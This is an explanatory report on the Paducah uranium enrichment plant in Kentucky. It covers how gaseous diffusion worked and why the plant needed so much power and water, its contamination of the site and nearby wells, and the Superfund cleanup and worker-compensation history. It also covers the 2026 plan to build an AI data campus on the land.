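# The Paducah uranium enrichment plant, its contamination and cleanup, and the plan to build an AI data campus there

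## How the Paducah plant enriched uranium, and why it needed so much power and water

In July 2026 the US Department of Energy (DOE) chose the investment firm Brookfield to build an AI data center campus on federal land near Paducah, Kentucky, where a government plant enriched uranium from 1952 to 2013. The energy company NextEra Energy would build a gas-fired power station and batteries to supply it. The partners call the whole project the Paducah American Energy Hub. NextEra Energy's *DOE Site in Western Kentucky Revitalized with Data Center Campus* (2026) puts its cost at $100 billion. The partners still have to negotiate the definitive agreements.

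The Paducah Gaseous Diffusion Plant drew about 3 gigawatts of electricity at its peak, while the planned AI campus could draw up to 1.8 gigawatts at full size. The watt is the unit of power, which is the rate of using energy. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, and a gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts. ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026) gives the utility industry's rule of thumb that one gigawatt can power about 750,000 homes. At its peak, then, the plant used as much electricity as more than two million homes because of the way it separated uranium.

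### The site and its neighbors

The plant stands on a 3,556-acre site in McCracken County, about ten miles west of the city of Paducah and 3.5 miles south of the Ohio River, according to the U.S. Department of Energy (DOE)'s *Environmental Baseline Survey Report for the Title Transfer of Parcel 1* (2025). DOE owns the whole site. A fence encloses the industrial core of about 615 acres. DOE licenses most of the rest to the state as part of the West Kentucky Wildlife Management Area, where people hunt and ride horses.

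The small communities of Grahamville and Heath lie within two miles east of the plant, and scattered homes line the country roads to the east and south. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned power producer, has its Shawnee power station north of the plant. The plant sits on a low divide between Bayou Creek to the west and Little Bayou Creek to the east, which flow north and join near the Ohio River.

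Superfund is the federal program for cleaning up the country's most contaminated places under a 1980 law, CERCLA. The Paducah site has been on its National Priorities List since May 1994, and DOE expects the cleanup to last until 2065.

### Separating molecules that differ by less than one percent

Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, atoms of the same element that differ in mass. About 0.711% of it is uranium-235, whose nuclei split readily and release energy. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is slightly heavier. Most power reactors need fuel with 3% to 5% uranium-235. Enrichment reaches that level by moving uranium-235 out of one batch of uranium and into another, so an enrichment plant always produces a small stream of enriched uranium and a much larger stream of depleted uranium.

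The isotopes are almost identical chemically, so the practical way to separate them is by mass. Gaseous diffusion does this with a gas, and the only suitable uranium gas is uranium hexafluoride (UF6), whose molecules each contain one uranium atom and six fluorine atoms. UF6 is solid at room temperature and becomes a gas above 135 degrees Fahrenheit, according to *Gaseous Diffusion Plants*, a page by Centrus, the plant's former operator. Natural fluorine has only one isotope, of mass 19, so any difference in mass between two UF6 molecules comes from the uranium. A molecule containing uranium-235 has a mass of 235 + (6 × 19) = 349, and one containing uranium-238 has a mass of 352.

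Those two numbers determine the most that a single pass can enrich the gas. The derivation in *Enrichment processes*, by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), starts from the fact that all the molecules in a gas at one temperature have the same average kinetic energy, ½mv². Lighter molecules therefore move faster, in inverse proportion to the square root of their mass. For UF6, the ratio of average speeds is √(352/349), or about 1.0043. If the gas presses against a wall full of microscopic holes, the lighter molecules reach the holes 0.43% more often, and the gas on the far side is richer in uranium-235 by that factor, which is called the ideal separation factor of a stage.

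The wall, or barrier, was the hardest part to make. Its pores have to be much narrower than the distance a molecule travels between collisions, because collisions inside a pore even out the speed difference that separates lighter molecules from heavier ones. SIPRI puts that distance at about 85 nanometers under working conditions and a suitable pore at about 25. The barrier also has to be only a few thousandths of a millimeter thick, yet withstand a pressure difference for years while in contact with a very corrosive gas. American plants used bundles of barrier tubes made from nickel powder fused under heat and pressure.

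A stage was the basic unit of equipment around that barrier. The gas moved through it as follows, according to the NRC's *Module 2.0* (2008), part of a training course by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission:

1. A compressor with its own electric motor drew in gas from two directions, slightly enriched gas from the stage below and slightly depleted gas from the stage above, and raised the pressure of the mixture.
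2. The compressed gas entered a tank called a converter, where the pressure forced part of it through the walls of the barrier tubes.
3. A cooler, usually inside the converter, removed the heat that compression had added.
4. The gas that had crossed the barrier went up to the next stage's compressor. The gas that had not crossed went back down to the stage below, where it could try again.

The gas loses pressure as it crosses the barrier, so every stage had to compress and cool it again for an enrichment gain of less than half a percent.

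### How many stages

Each stage multiplies the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238. In natural uranium that ratio is 0.711/99.289, or 0.00716. At 5% enrichment it is 5/95, or 0.0526, which is 7.35 times as high. If every stage achieved the full ideal factor of 1.00429, reaching 5% would take ln 7.35 ÷ ln 1.00429, or about 466 stages in a row.

The gain in real stages was much smaller. As the lighter molecules pass through the barrier, the remaining gas gets poorer in uranium-235, and when half the gas crosses, this effect alone cuts the gain by about 30%. Collisions in the pores and molecules drifting backward through the barrier reduce it further. According to the NRC, the actual gain was only about 0.14% per stage, and at that rate the same calculation gives roughly 1,425 stages. A plant also needs stages below the point where natural uranium enters, to strip more uranium-235 from the depleted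 stream.

Paducah had 1,760 stages in its four main process buildings and another 60 in a smaller one, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *DOE Paducah Site Tour* (2012), although another slide in the presentation gives a total of 1,860. The two largest buildings each measured about 1,100 by 970 feet. The four main buildings had 74 acres under roof in total, and the plant had about 400 miles of process piping.

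The stages formed two parallel chains, called cascades, built to enrich uranium up to 2.75%, which is below reactor grade. For decades Paducah shipped this partly enriched uranium to sister plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Portsmouth, Ohio, which enriched it further. In 2001 the NRC first approved enrichment at Paducah to the 4% to 5% that power plants require. The operator reached that level by feeding the product through the cascade again, which in effect made the chain longer.

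The plant's later operation can be used to check the 0.14% figure. In a typical arrangement, it produced uranium enriched to 4.5% and depleted uranium at 0.29%. If all 1,760 stages had run in a single line between those two levels, each would have contributed about 0.16%. The two cascades overlapped, so the true gain per stage must have been somewhat higher, but for most plausible amounts of overlap it was still less than half the ideal.

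### From separation to gigawatts

Kilograms of product are a poor measure of what an enrichment plant does. A kilogram at 5% takes more sorting than a kilogram at 3%, and the effort also depends on how much uranium-235 the operator leaves in the depleted stream. The industry instead counts separative work units (SWU). The definition assigns each kilogram of uranium a value that depends on its fraction *x* of uranium-235:

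V(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) ln[*x*/(1 − *x*)]

The value is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the mixture gets purer in either direction. The separative work is the total value of the uranium that leaves the plant minus the total value of the uranium that enters it. The NRC gives the daily flows for Paducah at a load of 1,800 MW, which happens to be the most that the campus may draw:

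| Stream | Uranium per day (kg) | Uranium-235 | Value per kg | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium in | 30,312 | 0.711% | 4.869 | 147,590 |
| Enriched uranium out | 3,033 | 4.5% | 2.780 | 8,430 |
| Depleted uranium out | 27,279 | 0.29% | 5.806 | 158,390 |

The outputs minus the input come to about 19,230 SWU a day, which matches the NRC's figure of 19,251 within rounding. The table also shows that every kilogram of reactor-grade uranium took ten kilograms of natural uranium and left nine kilograms of waste or surplus, which is why so much depleted uranium accumulated at the plant.

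Running at 1,800 MW for 24 hours takes 43.2 million kilowatt-hours, the unit on a household electricity bill. The plant makes 19,251 SWU in that time, so each SWU takes about 2,240 kilowatt-hours. At that rate, it makes 7.0 million SWU a year and uses 15.8 terawatt-hours (billion kilowatt-hours). Each kilogram of enriched uranium takes about 14,200 kilowatt-hours, somewhat more than one home uses in a year by the rule of thumb above.

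SIPRI gives a range of 2,300 to 3,000 kilowatt-hours per SWU for diffusion plants in general, so Paducah in this arrangement used slightly less electricity per SWU than the low end of that range. A calculation with round numbers gives a similar result. Producing 8 million SWU in a year at 2,500 kilowatt-hours each would take 20 terawatt-hours, an average of 2.3 GW. Paducah used less power than that toward the end. In 2012 its normal load was 1,600 to 1,700 MW, compared with a design peak of 3,040 MW, according to the U.S. Department of Energy. The normal load averages about 0.9 MW per stage, and the largest motors, at 3,300 horsepower, could draw about 2.5 MW.

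Operators varied the plant's load between 700 and 2,000 MW depending on production targets and the price of power, on which the plant was spending about $500 million a year. In summer they cut the load to about 900 MW. They could freeze some of the UF6 out of the cascade to save on pumping, then warm it and return it later. Stopping altogether was less attractive because a diffusion cascade takes perhaps three weeks to settle into steady production, by SIPRI's estimate, as the gas has to pass through so many stages.

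A gas centrifuge avoids most of this pumping. It spins UF6 in a cylinder so fast that the heavier molecules crowd toward the wall, and a circulating flow inside the machine increases the difference in concentration between its two ends. SIPRI gives the example of a centrifuge with a radius of 10 centimeters that turns 800 times a second. The force at its wall is more than 250,000 times gravity, and its ideal separation gain is 14.7%, over 16 times that of diffusion. A centrifuge plant therefore needs far fewer successive steps, and it doesn't have to push the gas through a barrier at each one, so it uses much less electricity per SWU. Early centrifuges were hard to balance and tended to shake themselves apart, which is one reason diffusion stayed in use so long. By 2012 Paducah was the only diffusion plant still enriching uranium in the United States.

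### Where the heat went

More than 90% of the plant's electricity turned into heat as the compressors squeezed the gas, according to the U.S. Department of Energy. Some of this heat kept the UF6 from freezing onto the equipment, and hot water from the process buildings warmed nine other buildings, including the cafeteria and the laboratory. But the cascade ran at roughly 290 degrees Fahrenheit, and without constant cooling the barriers would have worked less well and the compressors would have worn out sooner.

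A refrigerant called R-114 carried heat away from the gas. The plant held about 8 million pounds of it. Liquid R-114 boiled in a coil inside each converter, and the vapor rose to a condenser high above. Water cooled the condenser, turning the vapor back into liquid, which flowed down to the coil by gravity. The warmed water went through underground pipes to cooling towers, one set for each process building, where part of it evaporated and carried the heat into the air. The rest returned to the condensers. About 500 million gallons of water circulated every day.

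The plant had to keep replacing water that evaporated from its cooling towers. At a load of 900 MW, the towers needed about 12 million gallons a day from the Ohio River, and DOE's tour guides put evaporation at 12 to 25 million gallons a day, depending on the load. The lower figure looks a little high for evaporation. Evaporating a kilogram of water removes about 2.4 million joules, so 900 MW of heat can evaporate only about 8.5 million gallons a day. Most of the difference was probably blowdown, water that the operators drained off to remove the salts and other impurities left by evaporation. The cooling water contained chemicals to prevent corrosion, so the blowdown had to go through a treatment plant before it reached a stream.

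The whole site took an average of 26 million gallons of water a day from the river in 2012, including drinking water, with peaks of 30 to 32 million. Enrichment stopped in 2013. The site now uses about 10 MW of power and 3 million gallons of water a day, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Paducah Background*. Much of the equipment that supplied the additional power and water is still there, which is why Paducah's mayor, George Bray, called the site ideal for a large data center (Niemeyer, 2026, *Data centers need massive power*).

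## 1950 to 1988: building and running the plant, and how it contaminated the site

In August 1950, two months after the Korean War began, the US government decided to double its gaseous diffusion capacity, which was then at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a predecessor of the Department of Energy (DOE) that ran the nuclear weapons program, wanted to disperse most of the new capacity. It considered eight areas in the Southeast and narrowed them to three wartime munitions works, in Paducah; Shreveport, Louisiana; and Marshall, Texas. It approved Paducah on October 18, 1950, according to DOE's *Phase II Independent Investigation of the Paducah Gaseous Diffusion Plant* (2000), which covers the plant's history up to 1990.

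The land was farms and orchards until the Army acquired it in 1942. Army contractors made TNT there, just west of where the enrichment plant now stands, until August 1945. After the war, private owners farmed some of the land again (Department of Energy, 2025), and the AEC acquired it in 1951.

Construction of the plant began on January 2, 1951. Four days later TVA started building the Shawnee power station to supply part of the electricity, and in February Electric Energy, Incorporated began building a second station across the Ohio River at Joppa, Illinois. The first two process buildings, C-331 and C-333, held 400 and 480 stages. They started up in September 1952 and made their first product in November. By then the AEC had authorized two more, C-335 and C-337, which began running in 1954 and brought the total to 1,760 main stages. Construction ended in 1956.

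Union Carbide, which already ran the Oak Ridge plant, operated Paducah for the government until Martin Marietta replaced it in 1984. The plant had about 1,700 workers in 1954 and 2,500 by 1978. It was the largest employer in a farming region and paid much better than other local work.

### Feeding the sister plants

The AEC chose the site for Paducah's later sister plant, at Portsmouth, in August 1952, according to the Department of Energy's *Needs Assessment* (2003). Paducah sent its partly enriched uranium, at 1% to 3% uranium-235, to Portsmouth or Oak Ridge. Until 1964, UF6 also entered the whole system at Paducah, according to *Paducah Gaseous Diffusion Plant Information*, a page by EECAP, a group that helps nuclear workers claim compensation.

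Uranium often arrived as an oxide powder, which a feed plant in buildings C-410 and C-420 turned into UF6. Hydrogen first reduced the powder to a simpler oxide. Hydrogen fluoride then converted that oxide into uranium tetrafluoride (UF4), a powder that workers called green salt, and fluorine gas converted the green salt into UF6. The feed plant ran from 1953 to 1964 and from 1968 to 1977. A separate metals plant, C-340, converted UF6, usually depleted, into green salt and uranium metal for weapons.

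Paducah's enriched uranium went at first into military reactors and weapons, and later into fuel for power plants, according to the Department of Energy's *Paducah Site* (2024). The military and civilian periods overlapped. The metals plant was still making uranium metal for weapons in October 1973, and crews at Paducah took apart weapons components until 1985.

### TCE from degreasing

Oil and grease react with UF6, so the parts that touched the gas had to be clean. Workers cleaned them mainly with the solvent trichloroethylene (TCE). Most of the cleaning took place in C-400, a building that opened in April 1953, where an overhead crane lowered valves and converter parts into vats of TCE. Two programs to upgrade the cascade, from 1954 to 1961 and from 1973 to 1981, added to the cleaning work. In the second, crews removed compressors and converters cell by cell while the rest of the cascade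 kept running, and much of this equipment went through C-400.

Former workers told Department of Energy investigators that pouring TCE down the drains at C-400 and many other buildings was accepted practice from the plant's early years through the 1970s. They also dumped it on the ground outside buildings and in the electrical switchyards while cleaning equipment. They apparently believed it would evaporate and do no harm.

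Physical evidence supports these recollections. In June 1986 a subcontractor digging along a storm sewer at C-400 found a large volume of TCE in the ground. Nobody established how long it had been leaking or how much had escaped, so there is no reliable total for the site's main chemical contaminant. A second source was probably the compressor pit in the maintenance building, C-720. A plume, or spreading body of contaminated groundwater, was later found near the building. Investigators suspected a third source from before the plant opened, when builders degreased process piping outdoors near C-333.

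In 1956 plant hygienists were considering replacing carbon tetrachloride, a solvent whose dangers had been widely known since the 1920s, with TCE, which seemed safer. They knew TCE was toxic, and safety meetings that year covered its effects. But the plant's guide for 1960 allowed 200 parts per million in workroom air, four times the recommended limit in 2000. One mechanic remembered reaching into compressors with bare hands to clean them and often feeling lightheaded from the fumes.

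### Technetium, neptunium and plutonium from recycled uranium

Natural uranium contains no significant technetium, neptunium or plutonium. These elements came to Paducah from government reactors at Hanford, Washington, and Savannah River, South Carolina, which irradiated uranium to make plutonium and tritium for weapons. The government thought uranium was scarce relative to demand, according to a study by the Y-12 National Security Complex, so it recovered the uranium left in the spent fuel and reused it. Chemical separation removed most of the other elements but left traces in the recovered uranium.

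Paducah's feed plant took in this recycled uranium from 1953 to 1964 and intermittently from 1968 to 1977. In the years the plant used it, it averaged 19% of the cascade's feed, ranging from 3% in 1975 to 65% in 1973. The WISE Uranium Project, an information service on the uranium industry, quotes a DOE estimate that Paducah received about 90,000 metric tons of it, containing 661 kilograms of technetium-99, 18.4 kilograms of neptunium and 328 grams of plutonium.

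These totals agree with the investigators' figures for average concentration, although both may draw on the same records. The investigators put plutonium at 4 parts per billion, neptunium at 0.2 parts per million and technetium at 7 parts per million. In 90,000 tons of uranium, that comes to 360 grams, 18 kilograms and 630 kilograms.

Such small traces became a hazard because the process concentrated them. *Strategy for Characterizing Transuranics and Technetium Contamination in Depleted UF6 Cylinders* (Hightower, Dole and colleagues, 2000) describes the chemistry. Fluorine turned some of the plutonium and neptunium into gases, as it did uranium, but those gases became solid again when they reacted with leftover green salt and metal surfaces. About 99% of the plutonium therefore stayed in the feed plant's ash, filters and dust. A quarter of the neptunium also stayed there, half remained in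 the residue, or "heels," of emptied feed cylinders, and a quarter entered the cascade and coated the equipment. Technetium forms a stable gas, so most of it traveled with the UF6 to the top of the cascade and left with the enriched product or through the vents.

Much of the ash and residue then went to C-400, the building that was also leaking TCE. Workers there washed out cylinders and dissolved ash to recover the uranium. They also recovered neptunium and technetium for other government sites. The neptunium program began in 1958 and ended by March 1962, and the technetium program ran from 1960 to 1963.

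Waste liquid from these operations drained into the North-South Diversion Ditch and then into the creeks. Union Carbide reported in 1972 that the uranium recovery system had discharged 4,000 grams of neptunium and 191 grams of plutonium between 1956 and 1970. Those amounts are more than a fifth of the neptunium and more than half of the plutonium that Paducah is estimated to have received in total.

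The same waste liquids contained technetium-99, which has a half-life of 213,000 years and moves easily in groundwater. The plant began removing it from wastewater to protect the environment only in the mid-1970s.

The AEC approved some discharges. In 1963 it let the plant empty drums of waste solution containing thorium, neptunium and uranium into a ditch that led to the Ohio River. The plant had promised to keep concentrations in the river below the permitted level, and the AEC in effect applied its limit there, after dilution, instead of in the ditch. The investigators thought this might have misapplied the AEC's own rules, and concluded that it helped contaminate the ditches near the plant.

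### PCBs from electrical equipment

The plant drew gigawatts of power, so it needed many large transformers, which used polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs) as a coolant. Ventilation gaskets also contained PCBs as a fire retardant. PCBs reached the ground through discharges and probably through a burn pit in the northwest corner of the plant. Workers burned trash there until December 1967, and they helped it burn by adding waste oil, which likely contained PCBs and solvents.

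The plant first inventoried its PCBs in 1980, prompted by new federal rules, so the amount that escaped earlier is unknown. The plant was no slower than the rest of American industry to recognize the danger. Many workers wore clothing with PCBs on it, and some thought the PCB oil was good for dry skin.

### Uranium and chromium in burial grounds, creeks and air

Uranium was the largest source of contamination at the site, even though the plant's managers valued it and tried to recover it. A holding pond for waste from C-400 became a burial ground in 1957, and by 1977 workers had placed drums containing more than 6 million pounds of uranium there. In another burial ground, C-749, they put metal shavings that could catch fire in air. In the 1950s crews also dumped uranium powder from the metals plant into pits. Managers assumed that a layer of clay would keep all this out of the groundwater.

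The ordinary landfills also received uranium. The limit was 2 pounds of uranium per ton of waste, but investigators found no record that anyone had tested the waste for it. They did find records that floor sweepings went to the landfills in the 1960s and 1970s, when green salt and uranium oxide regularly covered the floors of some buildings. Trucks took concrete rubble, some of it radioactive, outside the fence to land that is now part of the wildlife area. Members of the public picked through one landfill for redwood and brass bolts from old cooling towers. Plant staff also spread sewage sludge on the lawns as fertilizer without realizing that it contained uranium.

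Scrap metal and empty drums piled up in the open from the late 1950s. One heap became known as Drum Mountain. Rain washed contamination from the piles into ditches and streams. The plant also sold scrap and used vehicles to the public after only spot checks, and the investigators judged that some items above the radiation limits probably left the site this way until the late 1980s.

The damage was easiest to see in Little Bayou Creek. Every day the plant pumped in about 500,000 gallons of cooling water containing 20 parts per million of chromium from a corrosion inhibitor, or about 14 metric tons of chromium a year. Parts of the creek died and turned yellow. A wastewater treatment plant that opened in 1977 improved the local streams considerably, and the plant later phased out chromium.

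About 60,000 kilograms of uranium went into the air between 1952 and 1990, three-quarters of it before 1965 and most of it from the feed and metals plants. This figure is uncertain because the plant did not measure its stack emissions until 1975, and staff had to estimate earlier releases from operating records. They thought the estimates were probably within a factor of two but could be off by a factor of five. The total also omits some accidents and deliberate venting.

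### How DUF6 built up, and what happens if a cylinder leaks

Most of the uranium that entered the cascade left it depleted. Pumps drew this depleted uranium hexafluoride (DUF6) from the bottom of the cascade, a condenser turned it into liquid, and the liquid ran into steel cylinders, where it cooled and solidified. Operators fed some of it back through the cascade to extract more uranium-235. The rest stayed at the site in a growing number of cylinders. In 1990 a DOE inspection team found that the plant still had no long-range plan for storing them safely.

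The DUF6 contains only small amounts of the contaminants that came with recycled uranium, because plutonium and neptunium stuck to equipment near where they entered the cascade and technetium moved toward the enriched end. Hightower and colleagues reviewed samples from more than 150 cylinders and found that levels of plutonium and similar elements were very low or too low to detect. The exception is a group of cylinders that had held recycled uranium and that operators reused to store DUF6 with the residue still inside. People who knew the work estimated that there were a few hundred of these. Identifying them would take a manual search of old records, some of which are in contaminated areas.

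The main danger from a leak is chemical. UF6 reacts with moisture in the air:

UF6 + 2H2O → UO2F2 + 4HF

The reaction makes uranyl fluoride, a uranium compound that can damage the kidneys, and hydrogen fluoride (HF), which burns the skin, eyes and lungs. In a cold cylinder, the UF6 is solid and normally below atmospheric pressure, so a small hole draws air in. Heating the cylinder turns the UF6 into liquid and gas under pressure.

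In November 1960, operators warming a feed cylinder in a water bath connected it to the cascade too early, and gas flowed backward and overfilled it. They noticed and closed the valve, but the bath kept heating the cylinder until it burst and released about 6,800 pounds of uranium. If all of it reacted with moisture, it would have produced about 2,300 pounds of hydrogen fluoride. The plant soon replaced the water baths with autoclaves, closed steam chambers that could contain a leak.

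Smaller releases were routine. In a typical quarter of the 1950s, 40 to 60 workers went to the plant's clinic after accidental releases of uranium, HF or fluorine. A report for one quarter of 1955 called the releases "minor" because only 12 men had needed attention.

### What managers and workers knew

Most of the evidence on this question comes from two investigations that DOE carried out after workers' allegations became public in August 1999. A court unsealed a whistleblower's lawsuit that month, three days after the first news reports, according to EHS Today's *Paducah Workers Seek the Truth*. Workers alleged that the plant had failed to protect them from uranium and plutonium, had not told them about the hazards, and had dumped waste in unapproved places on and off the site. In September workers told a congressional panel about poor precautions and decades of radiation exposure, as EHS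 Today's *Plutonium Contamination Threat Widens* (1999) reported.

The first investigation, published in October 1999, covered conditions since 1990. It faulted contractors for not warning the public of radioactive hazards, including "relatively high" plutonium levels in ditches outside the plant (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. Contractors Faulted in Uranium Plant Inquiry*). It found no immediate radiation danger to workers then at the plant (EHS Today, *Paducah Workers Not at Risk, DOE Concludes*).

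The second report, published in February 2000, covered 1952 to 1990. The Department of Energy was investigating itself, although no one on the team had taken part in the plant's past operations, according to its *Energy Department Issues Final Paducah Safety and Health Investigation Report* (2000). The team interviewed more than 200 people. Many had answered newspaper notices and were recalling events from 20 to 40 years earlier, so the team used their accounts cautiously. The team based its firmest findings on the plant's own documents.

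Those papers show that managers knew as early as 1953 that the recycled uranium contained plutonium. That September, urine tests found plutonium in two men who handled ash. The plant's radiation safety staff discovered neptunium in 1957 and understood that it was far more radioactive than uranium. But the neptunium program was secret. Documents used the code name "Trace," and most workers did not know neptunium was there.

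The most damaging document, a 1960 memorandum on neptunium, recorded that there were "possibly 300 people at Paducah who should be checked out," but that managers hesitated to study them closely because the union might use the results to demand hazard pay. The plant sent four people for testing in 1959 and 14 in 1962. The 1959 tests were negative, and the 1962 tests found no neptunium levels as high as half the permitted amount, although the urine tests were inconclusive.

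The staff seem to have been too confident about ordinary uranium. They assumed the body would quickly excrete it, which was a poor assumption for the insoluble dust from the metals plant or from grinding and welding. In January 1957 the safety department told managers that workers did not need to wash their hands before eating. In the late 1950s some of the department's staff inhaled or swallowed measured amounts of uranium to see how fast it left the body. In two tests in 1956, 14 people wearing respirators breathed air containing uranium fumes. The surviving papers do not make clear whether they had volunteered.

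The plant's safety program provided respirators, tested workers' urine and held frequent safety meetings. But the plant had between two and six radiation specialists for a workforce of up to 2,500, and they could only advise. Supervisors, who were under pressure to keep up production, decided whether to enforce the rules. The masks fitted badly, and the feed plant was usually hotter than 100 degrees Fahrenheit. Men who did not know about the neptunium had little reason to put up with the discomfort.

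Investigators found only two recorded radiation doses above the legal limit. In early 1968, two men cleaning cylinders at C-400 received estimated skin doses of 24 and 36 rem, when the quarterly limit was 10 rem. Other high doses may have gone unrecorded, because the plant did not measure doses to hands and feet, and before July 1960 it gave radiation badges only to selected employees.

Other claims remain unproven or impossible to measure. Some operators described "midnight negatives," in which crews vented UF6 through the roof at night to get equipment ready for maintenance sooner, and some said they had taken part. A single venting could in theory have released up to several thousand pounds of UF6, but the investigators could not determine how often it happened. One operator believed that a colleague had later died of severe HF burns, but the investigators found no document to support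 that.

The plant's managers knew they were releasing waste and relied on dilution in the Ohio River to make it acceptable. They paid much less attention to nearby creeks and groundwater. Federal environmental laws of the 1970s imposed new requirements, and in 1978 the plant's environmental staff wrote that the plant "is only partially meeting both present and planned regulations" on solid waste. Burial of radioactive waste then fell from about 330,000 pounds a year to 18,000 in the 1980s. Because burial was restricted and few places would take the waste, much of it accumulated in storage at the site.

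## 1988 to 2013: contaminated wells, Superfund listing, sick workers and closure

In August 1988, DOE found TCE and technetium-99 in four private wells north of the plant. Nobody had monitored groundwater outside the site before then, according to *Conducting Health Assessments and Consultations*, part of a report by the Agency for Toxic Substances and Disease Registry (ATSDR), a federal public health agency. So there is no direct record of how long the plant's neighbors had been drinking contaminated water.

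The U.S. Department of Energy's *Action Memorandum for the Water Policy at the Paducah Gaseous Diffusion Plant* (1994) reports that TCE in the first samples ranged from 1.5 to about 950 micrograms per liter. The federal drinking-water limit is 5, so the worst well had about 190 times the limit. Technetium-99 ranged from 25 to about 400 picocuries per liter. A picocurie is the amount of a radioactive substance that undergoes 0.037 decays per second. The limit for this kind of radiation is a dose of 4 millirem a year, which corresponds to about 900 picocuries per liter of technetium-99, so the first samples were below half the limit. Later sampling north of the plant found both substances above their limits.

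### Free water in exchange for locked wells

County emergency staff brought temporary water supplies to the affected homes. DOE offered water wherever the plant could detect any contamination. The plant could detect TCE down to 1 microgram per liter, a fifth of the legal limit. DOE then paid to extend a municipal water main along Kentucky Highway 358.

DOE also considered putting a filter on each well, but piped water was cheaper and more reliable. The filters would have used activated carbon to remove the TCE and a resin to remove the technetium. Each filter would have needed regular sampling and maintenance, the used carbon would have been hazardous waste, and the used resin would have been radioactive waste.

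The policy eventually covered every existing home and business between the site's northern boundary and the Ohio River, from Bethel Church Road in the west to Metropolis Lake Road in the east. Many of their wells were still clean, but the contamination might have spread to them. By the end of May 1994, 96 households and businesses had signed agreements and connected to the main. Of the four that had not signed, three already had municipal water, and the fourth was at the western edge of the area, away from the contamination.

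DOE agreed to pay reasonable water bills, based on how much each well had supplied. It would not pay for water for extra livestock or new houses on subdivided land, and newcomers had to pay their own bills. In return, owners agreed not to drill new wells or use their old ones. The ban covers water for gardening and farming as well as drinking, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Paducah Gaseous Diffusion Plant Water Policy Information for Residents & Businesses*. DOE first promised to pay only until December 1997, when it would reconsider, but it still pays the bills and keeps the old wells capped and locked.

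This arrangement does not clean the water, so it protects people only as long as they obey the ban. ATSDR warned that anyone who drilled a new well into the contaminated groundwater would face a health hazard.

### How the contamination reached the wells

The contaminated water is in the Regional Gravel Aquifer, a layer of gravel about 40 feet below the surface. The plant's managers had assumed that the clay above it would keep waste out. TCE got through partly because it is 46% denser than water. Unlike oil and gasoline, which float on groundwater, TCE sinks through the aquifer until it reaches a layer it can't easily penetrate, where it collects in pools.

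TCE is only slightly soluble, so groundwater flowing past these pools dissolves it slowly, and a large pool can feed a plume for decades after the last spill. A gallon of TCE weighs about 5.5 kilograms, enough to contaminate 290 million gallons of clean water to the legal limit. Even at 200 times the limit, or 1,000 micrograms per liter, it takes almost 1.5 million gallons of groundwater to carry away that one gallon. The plant used TCE until July 1, 1993.

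Technetium-99 can spread without a pool because it dissolves in groundwater as pertechnetate, a negatively charged ion. Most soil minerals also have negatively charged surfaces, so they do little to hold it back, and it moves nearly as fast as the water. DOE thought the most likely sources were contaminated scrap metal and waste TCE that contained technetium.

Groundwater under the plant flows generally north toward the Ohio River. By 1992 investigators had mapped three plumes of contaminated groundwater. The largest, the Northwest Plume, contained both TCE and technetium-99 and covered about 1,024 acres, compared with 615 acres for the plant's industrial core. This plume had the highest concentrations outside the site, with TCE above 1,000 micrograms per liter. The Northeast Plume contained TCE, and a third plume contained technetium-99.

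A map in the U.S. Department of Energy's 1998 review of the water policy shows the technetium plume reaching an intake inlet, presumably the cooling-water inlet of TVA's Shawnee power station on the river. If so, the plume was about three miles long.

### Superfund listing and the three-party agreement

After the discovery, DOE signed an order with the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) under the Superfund law, agreeing to investigate the contamination outside the site. The work began in May 1989. Investigators surveyed local well users, drilled more than 80 monitoring wells and concluded that TCE and technetium-99 were the main contaminants in the off-site groundwater.

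EPA put the site on the National Priorities List on May 31, 1994. The Superfund law requires a federal agency with a listed site to negotiate an agreement with EPA, and DOE, EPA and Kentucky completed theirs, the Federal Facility Agreement, in 1998. Under the agreement, DOE carries out the cleanup, while EPA and the state oversee its work and its choice of remedies. DOE must also tell EPA and the state at least 90 days before it sells or transfers any part of the site, and ensure cleanup there can continue, according to the Department of Energy.

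### Pumping water and heating soil

DOE and EPA chose the first groundwater remedy in July 1993, before the site was on the Superfund list, and Kentucky approved it. The plan was to pump water from the most contaminated part of the Northwest Plume, treat it and slow the plume's spread. ExchangeMonitor's *At Paducah* dates the opening of the treatment plant, C-612, to August 1995, seven years after DOE found the contaminated wells.

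C-612 removes TCE by air stripping, in which air blown through the water carries off the TCE, which evaporates easily. Technetium does not evaporate, so removing it requires ion exchange, in which water flows through a resin that takes up pertechnetate and releases a harmless ion in its place. DOE also built a pumping system for the Northeast Plume. In the early 1990s, DOE began a pilot study of iron filings, which can break down TCE by removing its chlorine.

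Pumping can keep a plume from spreading, but it only slowly removes the pools of solvent that feed it, so DOE also needed a way to remove the solvent at its source.

In August 2005, DOE, EPA and Kentucky agreed to use electrical resistance heating at the C-400 cleaning building. Large amounts of the solvent TCE had collected underground near the building's southeast and southwest corners (National Driller, 2005). Electrodes pass a current through damp soil, which heats up because it resists the current. TCE boils at about 189 degrees Fahrenheit, below the boiling point of water, and wells draw the vapor to the surface for treatment.

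The heating worked less well deep in the aquifer, where TCE sinks and settles, because groundwater moving through the gravel carried heat away. A substantial amount of solvent remained under C-400.

### The 1999 disclosures and the compensation law

The contamination outside the site became public in 1988 because of the wells, but the dangers inside the plant received much less attention until the disclosures of August 1999. The whistleblower's lawsuit unsealed that month relied on the False Claims Act, which lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf when they believe a contractor has cheated it. In 2016, Lockheed Martin, the successor to Martin Marietta, agreed to pay $5 million to settle the government's claims over the company's management of the plant.

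In October 2000 Congress passed the Energy Employees Occupational Illness Compensation Program Act, which pays people who became ill from work in the nuclear weapons industry, or their survivors. Cancer claims usually depend on estimates of the worker's radiation dose and the probability that it caused the disease. Congress exempted many workers at Paducah and the other two diffusion plants from that test. The government presumes that their work caused the cancer if they worked there for at least 250 days before February 1992, in jobs with enough potential exposure, and later developed a listed cancer. The basic payment is $150,000, plus medical care.

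This rule suits a plant with exposure records as poor as Paducah's. But a payment under the presumption is not evidence that radiation caused the recipient's cancer, so the number of awards doesn't measure how many people the plant made ill.

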